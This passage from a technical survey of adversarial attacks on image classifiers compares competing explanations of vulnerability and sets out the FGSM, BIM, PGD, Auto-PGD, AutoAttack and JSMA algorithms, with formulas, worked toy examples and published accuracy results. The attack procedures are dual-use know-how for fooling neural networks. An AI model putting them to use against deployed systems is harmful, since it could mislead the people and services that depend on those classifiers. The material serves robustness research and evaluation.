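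The estimate becomes much worse over longer steps. In ImageNet tests by Kurakin and colleagues, longer steps did not do proportionally more damage, as they would if the loss were linear. The table gives the accuracy of a normally trained network after attacks aimed at the least likely class. The network classified about 78% of unmodified images correctly. Any wrong answer counts as an error, even if it is not the target class.

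| ε (pixels from 0 to 255) | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after several small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

At ε = 2, a single step caused most of the errors that several steps could cause. At ε = 16, it caused no more errors than at ε = 4, while an attack that recomputed the gradient along the way made the model misclassify almost every input. The single step is therefore limited because the gradient at the original input becomes inaccurate farther away, not because adversarial examples are scarce.

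A ReLU network is exactly linear within regions of its input space and bends wherever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every bend along a line between two images. They found many bends between an image and its FGSM version, whereas the strictest form of the linear explanation would put both in the same region. The FGSM direction was also less linear than a random one. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the median ratio of bends per unit of distance (FGSM to random) was 1.36, and the middle half of cases fell between 0.99 and 1.76.

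Many slight bends could still add up to a nearly straight line, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the path. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average. They conclude that their results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

That conclusion is too strong for FGSM, which only needs the gradient to keep pointing in broadly the same direction. A 250% difference could come from a gradient that grew to 3.5 times its length without changing direction at all. The measurement does show that the linear estimate can be badly wrong about how much the output will change. The comparison with robust networks is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer bends for the same change in the input.

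Recent theory gives conditions under which a short gradient step must succeed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) considers convolutional networks with random weights and a single output whose sign gives the class. With high probability, three things hold. The output at a given input is no larger than some constant a, the gradient there is at least C long, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Everywhere in that neighbourhood, the gradient is then at least 2C/3 long. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least

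(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. The full proof covers both a single step and a continuous path. The argument needs only a large, fairly steady gradient, which is weaker than exact linearity. But it applies to random weights, and training could change any of the three conditions.

### Whether linearity is the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues supported their claim that linearity causes adversarial examples partly by testing a radial basis function (RBF) network, a highly nonlinear model that responds strongly only near certain points. FGSM at ε = 0.25 gave a shallow RBF network an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, against 60.6% on unmodified digits. They also compared how different models misclassified adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When a softmax classifier and the maxout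 network were both wrong, they assigned the same class 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for an RBF network and the maxout network was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the maxout network resembles a linear classifier.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also rules out some other explanations. Averaging twelve networks to cancel out individual quirks left an error rate of 91.1% against FGSM aimed at the whole group. A generative model, which learns what the images look like as well as their labels, had an error rate of 97.5% on adversarial examples. But the RBF result does not isolate the effect of linearity, because an RBF network also responds only locally, and that may be what keeps its confidence low. The deeper RBF networks tested in the paper could not fit the training data well.

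In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute the argument about dimension. The shift εmn grows with the number of pixels, but so does the output w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The perturbation then has the same relative effect at any resolution. To test this, they trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a flat boundary, on MNIST 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have over fifty times as many pixels.

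Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the same argument differently. In a standard network, the typical weight shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because designers scale the initial weights by 1/√n to keep signals from exploding or dying out from layer to layer. Replacing m with 1/√n turns the shift εmn into ε√n. In the example with 150,528 features, the average weight falls from 0.01 to about 0.0026 and the aligned shift from 10.5 to 2.7. The normal output does not grow with n, so vulnerability still increases, but in proportion to √n instead of n. They prove this for a wide class of ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of architecture.

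They then checked trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side, copying each pixel into its new neighbours. This multiplies the number of features by 64, so the theory predicts that the L1 norm of the gradient will grow eightfold. The norm and vulnerability both grew in line with √n, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. When they shrank real photographs instead, vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way.

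When both teams enlarged images without adding information, the neural networks became more vulnerable but the linear SVMs did not, which suggests that high dimension can make a model vulnerable but doesn't have to. Regularisation probably explains much of the difference. The SVM's weights formed a smooth pattern resembling an average 3 minus an average 7, which looked the same at either resolution. A network starts from random weights that differ from pixel to pixel, and ordinary training does little to smooth them out. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that stronger PGD training weakened and eventually removed the effect of image size on vulnerability, though it also reduced accuracy.

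Tanay and Griffin also built a high-dimensional linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images per class learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image along the gradient turns its right half grey and then the other colour, so a person would also see the change by the time the label changes.

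Their own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary between the classes. Real images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Tilting the boundary towards a direction of low variance barely affects which images fall on each side, but it can bring the boundary very close to all of them. They give a two-dimensional example with normally distributed data, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the label of only 0.2% of the data.

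Regularisation controlled this tilt in their experiments. They measured it as the angle from the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. On MNIST, the angle rose from about 5% of a right angle with strong regularisation to 92% with weak regularisation. Weak regularisation also produced fine, noise-like perturbations similar to those seen on deep networks. All these models were linear, so linearity cannot explain why some were so much more vulnerable than others.

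Deep networks may suffer from the same tilting, but Tanay and Griffin offer this only as a hypothesis and concede that they don't know how to regularise deep networks effectively. Even for linear models, their remedy worked only when they applied it directly to pixel values. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The loss gradient is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so an untilted boundary would make adversarial changes look more like changes between real images. This would fit the clearer gradients of adversarially trained networks.

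### Explanations based on data and features

Another account, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), traces vulnerability to patterns that really predict the label. The paper uses "feature" to mean any function of the image, not a single pixel. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will rely on useful features that small changes can reverse, including features that people cannot see.

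In their most striking experiment, they picked a different class as a target for each CIFAR-10 training image and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class. They then labelled the image with the target, so a picture that looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still achieved good accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set. If the perturbations had been meaningless noise, the new network could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

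They also built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way was substantially robust. When they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the training data contribute to vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not rule out other causes, and Nakkiran has constructed adversarial examples that do not rely on non-robust features.

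*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these patterns are useful to models in general. The datasets in the original experiments contain features extracted from networks trained on labelled images. A pattern that one such network can pass to another may not be useful to a model trained differently.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analyzed the distinction between useful and robust features mathematically for linear classifiers. Their data consist of blocks of features that differ in variance, relevance to the label and exposure to attack. As with logistic regression, the worst perturbation has a closed form and reduces the classifier's margin. The error rate under attack is the ordinary error rate plus the share of points that are classified correctly but lie close enough to the boundary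 for the attacker to push them across. Some directions in the data can be defended without losing accuracy, while defending others makes the classifier less accurate. Here too, all the models are linear, and the data determine how much an attacker can achieve.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. To estimate the set's dimension, they measured how evenly the samples spread across directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. A set that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image, so an attacker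 needs only a small change to reach it. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose to its maximum.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional confident sets tended to be more accurate under attack, and images tended to lie farther from those sets. This is a correlation, which could result from how each network was trained. The sampling may also inflate the dimension, because each search starts from noise that already spreads in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident. The account explains why misclassified inputs lie close to ordinary images, but not why a single gradient step so often finds them.

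Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, keep the idea that many small effects add up, but apply it to features inside the network. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features so that their effects all push in the same direction. The sum has the same form as εmn, with the overlaps between features in place of the pixel weights.

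The experiments used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increases superposition, and it generally made the networks more vulnerable to a one-step L2 attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. These results are good evidence of a causal link in both directions between superposition and vulnerability, though only in toy networks.

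For ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, they could vary robustness but could not vary superposition or measure it directly. As a proxy, they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time and should be less accurate when features overlap more. The autoencoders reconstructed robust versions of the network more accurately. This suggests that robust training reduces superposition in a real network, but they did not test whether reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

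## The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

BIM replaces FGSM's single step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient before each. PGD usually adds a random starting point.

### The steps of BIM

Kurakin and colleagues defined BIM for pixels from 0 to 255. It starts from the original image, x₀ = x. Each iteration computes the loss gradient at the current image, moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign, and clips the result:

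xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₙ, y)))

The clipping enforces two limits at once. If a pixel's original value is x and its proposed value is x′, its new value is

min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

The inner maximum keeps the pixel from falling below 0 or more than ε below its original value, and the outer minimum keeps it from rising above 255 or more than ε above its original value. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 100 can range from 84 to 116, but one that starts at 250 can only range from 234 to 255. The limits are relative to the original image, not the previous step, so the perturbation never exceeds ε however long the attack runs.

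Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations. That gives 5 iterations at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule heuristically to let pixels reach the edge of the permitted range while keeping the amount of computation reasonable. The rule leaves little room for correction. At ε = 16, a pixel must move a net 16 steps in one direction to reach its limit, so at most two of its 20 steps can go the wrong way.

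A targeted version lowers the loss for the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₙ, y_LL)))

The network's prediction on the original image determines y_LL, which then stays fixed. For a well-trained network, this class is usually very different from the true one, such as an airplane for a picture of a dog. The step size and number of iterations are the same as before.

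### A loss that defeats a single step

If the signs of the gradient never change, BIM ends at the same image as FGSM once it has taken enough steps. This happens on the two-class toy classifier because its logits are linear. The two methods differ when changing one feature alters the effect of another.

Let u and v be the changes to two features, each limited to the range −1 to 1, and let the loss be 3u + v − 5uv. The derivative with respect to u is 3 − 5v, and the derivative with respect to v is 1 − 5u. At the starting point (0, 0) these are 3 and 1, so FGSM raises both features and moves to (1, 1). The linear estimate of the gain is 4, but the loss falls from 0 to −1, because the term −5uv subtracts 5 at (1, 1) and doesn't affect the derivatives at (0, 0).

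BIM with steps of 0.25 takes a different path:

| Step | Derivatives before the step (u, v) | New point (u, v) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.6875 |
| 2 | 1.75, −0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3, −1.5 | 0.75, −0.25 | 2.9375 |
| 4 | 4.25, −2.75 | 1, −0.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.5, −4 | 1, −0.75 | 6 |
| 6 | 6.75, −4 | 1, −1 | 7 |

The first step takes u past 0.2, where the derivative with respect to v changes sign, so from then on BIM lowers v. Clipping holds u at 1 in the last two steps. The final loss of 7 is the highest possible, because the loss is linear in each feature separately. Its maximum therefore lies at a corner of the square, and the other three corners give −1, 3 and −9.

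### White-box results on Inception networks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on four ImageNet classifiers: two Inception v3 networks with different random initial weights, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. The table gives the range across the four networks for 1,000 images at ε = 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

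| Attack | Wrong answer | True class not among the five most likely |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 40–55% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 70–76% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 99–100% | 94–97% |

These figures cover all images, including the roughly 22% that such networks misclassify without any attack. BIM's lead over FGSM is modest in the first column and much larger in the second. When BIM succeeded, it nearly always pushed the true class out of the top five, whereas FGSM often left the true class in the top five.

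BIM also gained little from a larger limit. Against a normally trained Inception v3, it left 31.4% of images correctly classified at ε = 2 and 25.9% at ε = 16, where the least-likely-class version left almost none. In their other paper, Kurakin and colleagues raised ε to 128 and found that BIM outperformed FGSM only below about 48. Beyond that, FGSM's perturbation makes the images unrecognisable even to people, so its success there is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

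### Why a fixed target helped

The two iterated attacks used the same steps, so the difference must come from the loss. Kurakin and colleagues do not explain how. Part of the explanation is that any wrong class counts as an error, so the least-likely-class attack can succeed even if the model never predicts the target class.

Rounding may also matter, since the true-label gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident. In a targeted attack, the weight on the target's logit starts close to −1 and stays large until the target's probability is close to 1. Rounding would explain why BIM failed on about a quarter of the images almost regardless of ε. But Inception v3 training normally includes label smoothing, which discourages probabilities very close to 1, so rounding probably does not account for so many failures.

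A better-supported explanation is that the true-label loss does not direct the attack toward a particular class. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three classes and an input that is a single number. Raising the number raises class 1's score, but not enough to overtake the true class within the perturbation limit. Lowering it enough makes class 2 overtake the true class. An untargeted attack moves in whichever direction increases the loss from its starting point, and half of all random starting points in this example lead it toward class 1. An attack that targets class 2 succeeds from any starting point.

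They prove that, for a linear classifier, aiming at each wrong class in turn always finds the most damaging input. They ran a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, an untargeted attack with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time, but this rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the wrong classes could be reached. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and they constructed cases where the untargeted attack does better.

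This explains why a fixed target helps, but not why a distant one would, and later attacks do well with nearby targets. Croce and Hein targeted the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Their targeted attack beat its untargeted counterpart in 35 of 36 comparisons, by as much as 12 percentage points, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes). A distant class may still have an advantage, because its logit probably depends on different pixels from the true class's logit. The logits of two dog breeds may depend on many of the same pixels, and those effects partly cancel in the gradient. The Inception experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

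### What PGD added

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as one half of a larger optimisation problem. A robust classifier needs weights θ that keep the loss low even for the worst permitted perturbation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation with the weights held fixed, and adversarial training performs the outer minimisation. In this view, FGSM and BIM both solve the inner maximisation approximately, and the better attack reaches a higher loss.

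Projected gradient descent is a standard method for constrained optimization. It takes a gradient step and then projects the result, meaning it moves to the nearest permitted point. The attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. The projection is identical to BIM's clipping under an L∞ limit, while under an L2 limit it shortens any perturbation longer than the limit.

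Mądry and colleagues also started each run from a random point in the permitted region and restarted the attack many times, keeping the most damaging result. The two-variable loss shows how the starting point can matter. At (−1, 1) the loss is only 3, but the derivatives are −2 for u and 6 for v, so the next step would push both features past their limits, and the attack stops there. With very small steps, every start where v exceeds u + 0.4 leads to this corner, and that region covers 32% of the square. BIM's starting point happens to lie outside it. A single random start is therefore riskier than BIM here, but three random starts all fail only about 3% of the time.

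Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to see how much restarts could help on real networks. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the region, so the attack had found many separate maxima of similar height. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which an FGSM step cannot do. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima, and so called PGD a universal "first-order adversary".

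Extra steps and restarts still affected accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps, at ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The conjecture has held up fairly well for these two networks. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues reduced the published MNIST model's accuracy to 88.21% by tuning ordinary PGD, and the CIFAR-10 model's to 44.03% by targeting each wrong class. On many other models, PGD with default settings has missed far more adversarial examples.

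### Steps that are too small, and steps that never settle

A random start can increase the distance a pixel needs to travel to 2ε, because the pixel may start at −ε when its best value is +ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore uses 40 steps of 2ε/40 after a random start, compared with ε/40 when the attack starts from the original image. The 40-step attack on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01, so a pixel could travel only 0.4 out of a possible 0.6. Their 100-step attack could cover the whole range, which may explain part of its advantage.

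Small steps can also leave an attack stuck at a poor local maximum. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested two training methods that need little computation and had seemed to make networks robust. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of training images. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at ε = 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale).

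| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing gives almost no protection against the strongest attack, although it looks like a substantial defence under the default settings, shown in the first column. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts reached a high loss, so the tight clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw is not a general property of networks.

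Large fixed steps, by contrast, can overshoot. A sign step moves each pixel by exactly α, however slight the slope, unless the derivative is zero. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel rises by 0.1, and the step is 0.25. Its perturbation goes from 0 to 0.25, returns to 0 and repeats this indefinitely. A step proportional to the gradient would shrink as the slope flattened, but *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) points out that the sign function discards the gradient's magnitude. Halving the step to 0.125 would bring the pixel within 0.025 of its best value.

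In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found such cycles in many networks, always on the edge of the permitted region. Clipping holds some pixels at their limits while the others jump back and forth. In one CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7, so about 15% of the pixels reversed direction at every step. Each step depends only on the current image, so once a perturbation repeats exactly, the attack repeats the same cycle forever.

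PGD can be stopped early without changing its result once an iterate repeats. In tests with a budget of 1,000 iterations per image, this cut total iterations by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models, but by less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 models, where most runs used the whole budget without repeating. When PGD did fool a network, the median attack took only two or three steps. Long runs therefore use nearly all their iterations on images for which PGD never fools the network.

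### Auto-PGD and the choice of loss

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to choose its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. At set checkpoints it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

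The second condition detects cycles. After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found and searches more finely from there. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and later ones are closer together, so a run of 100 iterations has checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With more iterations, the attack can explore with large steps for longer before it starts refining.

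They also replaced the loss. Cross-entropy can fail when the logits are very large, as in the CIFAR-10 model whose gradient rounded to zero. The margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, avoids softmax and is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. But its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

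DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the DLR loss, but it makes the cross-entropy gradient almost zero.

They tested both changes on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. The fixed-step figures in the table are for PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six fixed-step versions.

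| Loss | Average accuracy, fixed step | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adapting the step lowered average accuracy by one or two percentage points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by four or five. The difference between losses was far larger than this average for one CIFAR-10 defence, which kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% against the version with targeted DLR.

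No loss function is best on every network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average but sometimes worse than cross-entropy. Switching from one loss to another during a run made the attack stronger than using either alone. Combining cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss lowered average accuracy by a further 1.39 percentage points.

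Doldo and colleagues dispute the value of the adaptive step and report that ordinary PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but their evidence is doubtful. For one CIFAR-10 network, they report an accuracy of 69.35% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and five restarts, and 62.01% against ordinary PGD. Croce and Hein had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 61.74% using Auto-PGD with the same loss, the same ε and a single run. The discrepancy suggests a fault in the later test's set-up. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute unreliable robustness tests more generally to mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets.

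### Standard evaluations in 2025 and 2026

The usual standard is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD with DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that needs no gradients.

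AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Using different kinds of attack guards against overrating a defence that happens to defeat one kind. In the original tests on 49 published models without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the models' own papers had reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those.

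RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack for its rankings. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a specific defence, because new defences might otherwise become tuned to AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

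Research papers commonly report PGD alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack. Some researchers run a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. This error is small for most purposes, but it could change the order of closely ranked models.

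Smaller studies may use PGD alone. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20 steps of size 0.25ε from three random starts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. During the attacks, the loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different accuracy under attack, so a loss that climbs smoothly and levels off is not good evidence of how robust a network is. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks better.

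Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack tests a single value of ε, although the ranking of models can change with ε, and that users cannot trade accuracy against computation. They selected combinations of attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation, so that one run gives a model's accuracy at every ε. The pool included a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its perturbation limit as it runs. They tested the largest combination on 13 models that they had not used to select the attacks. It matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of them under L∞ and on 12 under L2.

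The gains under L∞ were small because AutoAttack already scored above 98% of the best achievable result on all 13 models. Scionis and colleagues define that best result by running every attack in their pool, so an attack outside the pool could still find smaller perturbations.

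## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

While FGSM and BIM make small changes to every pixel, JSMA makes large changes to a few. It always tries to make the model predict a chosen target class. In each round, it uses the Jacobian to rank the pixels, changes the two highest-ranked ones and checks whether the model now predicts the target class.

### A network with two inputs

Papernot and colleagues introduced the idea with their small AND network, whose output rises from 0.11 to 0.95 when the second input moves from 0.37 to 0.43 and the first stays at 1. They round inputs and outputs to the nearest whole number before comparing them with the AND function. At (1, 0.37), the correct answer is 1 AND 0, or 0, and the network's output also rounds to 0. At (1, 0.43), the correct answer is still 0 but the output rounds to 1, so changing one input by 0.06 has produced an adversarial example.

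The derivative of the output with respect to the second input is large in a narrow band between the region where the network outputs 0 and the region where it outputs 1, and small almost everywhere else. An attacker who starts at (1, 0.37) can tell from the derivative that raising the second input will change the output quickly. Papernot and colleagues concluded that an attacker should concentrate on features with large derivatives, which shortens the search and keeps the total change to the input small.

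### The algorithm

The attacker supplies an image, a target class t, the amount θ by which to change each selected pixel, and a limit Υ on the percentage of pixels that may change. The search set starts with all the pixels. Each round then has five steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Use a saliency map for class t to score every pair of pixels in the search set.
3. Change both pixels of the highest-scoring pair by θ.
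4. Drop either pixel from the search set if its value is now 0 or 1.
5. Classify the new image and stop if the answer is t.

The attack fails if the search set is empty or the attack reaches the maximum number of rounds before the model classifies the image as the target class. For an MNIST image, this maximum is 784 × Υ/200, rounded down, because each round changes two pixels. A limit of Υ = 14.5% allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels (14.29% of the image).

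In their main experiments, Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, so every selected pixel becomes fully white and leaves the search set at once. An early choice that turns out to be useless therefore stays in the image, whereas BIM can reverse a pixel's direction at any later step. With a smaller θ, the attack can select the same pixel several times, until the pixel reaches the end of its range. Papernot and colleagues kept +1 because lower values meant changing more pixels.

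As printed, the algorithm also includes pixels that are already white in its search, though a change of +1 cannot affect them. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) exclude these pixels from the start in their versions of the attack.

### The two saliency maps

For each pixel i, let αᵢ be the derivative of the target's output and βᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The map for brightening pixels is

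S⁺ᵢ = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0, and otherwise αᵢ · |βᵢ|

The first condition rejects any pixel that would lower the target's output when brightened. The second rejects any pixel that would raise the sum of the other outputs, even if it also raises the target's. Brightening any of the remaining pixels raises the target's output and lowers the sum of the others, and the product ranks these pixels.

Darkening a pixel reverses the effect of each derivative, so the second map reverses both conditions:

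S⁻ᵢ = 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0, and otherwise |αᵢ| · βᵢ

A pixel now qualifies if brightening it would lower the target and raise the others, because darkening it does the opposite.

The toy classifier shows how strict these conditions are. It correctly classifies the image with values (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) as A. If the target is B, α is B's row of weights and β is A's.

| Pixel | α | β | Score for brightening | Score for darkening |
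|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Darkening the first pixel to 0 does change the answer to B. The brightening map identifies no pixel to change, although turning the third pixel white would also give B. That pixel meets both conditions, but its score is zero because it is multiplied by β, which is zero.

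The product is generally larger for pixels that moderately raise the target output and moderately lower the others than for pixels with one strong effect and one weak one. A pixel with α = 5 and β = −0.1 scores 0.5, while one with α = 1 and β = −1 scores 1, even though the first pixel's effect on the target alone is far larger than the second's two effects combined. Papernot and colleagues present the product as a convenient way to compare features and do not derive it from the goal of making the network predict the target class.

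### Why JSMA scores pairs

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both conditions, so they add up the derivatives of two pixels and apply the conditions to the totals. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum over the other classes of 0.1. It would be an excellent choice except that it raises the other outputs very slightly, and the map rejects it. A second pixel has a target derivative of −0.5 and a sum of −6. The map rejects this one too, because it lowers the target slightly. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so they qualify with a score of

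4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55

Each pixel offsets the other's small unfavorable effect. In the toy classifier, the third and fourth pixels together have α = 1 and β = −1, which gives a score of 1. Turning both white lowers A's logit to 0.8 and raises B's to 1.6. No other pair qualifies for brightening.

Searching by pairs can also miss a pixel that is useful on its own. The first pixel of the toy image scores 1 for darkening by itself, but each possible partner cancels one of its two effects, so no pair has a positive score. This should be rare in an image with hundreds of pixels, where a useful pixel has many possible partners.

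*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) says the single-pixel map is strict mainly because of its second condition, since the sum over the other classes often has the wrong sign. Descriptions of JSMA often show only the single-pixel formula. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) also shows only this formula, but a footnote adds that both the original attack and the cleverhans software select pairs of pixels.

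### Logits or probabilities

The formulas work with either the logits or the probabilities as the network's outputs, but the two choices give very different attacks. Probabilities sum to 1, so anything that raises the target's probability lowers the total of the others by the same amount. For every pixel,

βᵢ = −αᵢ

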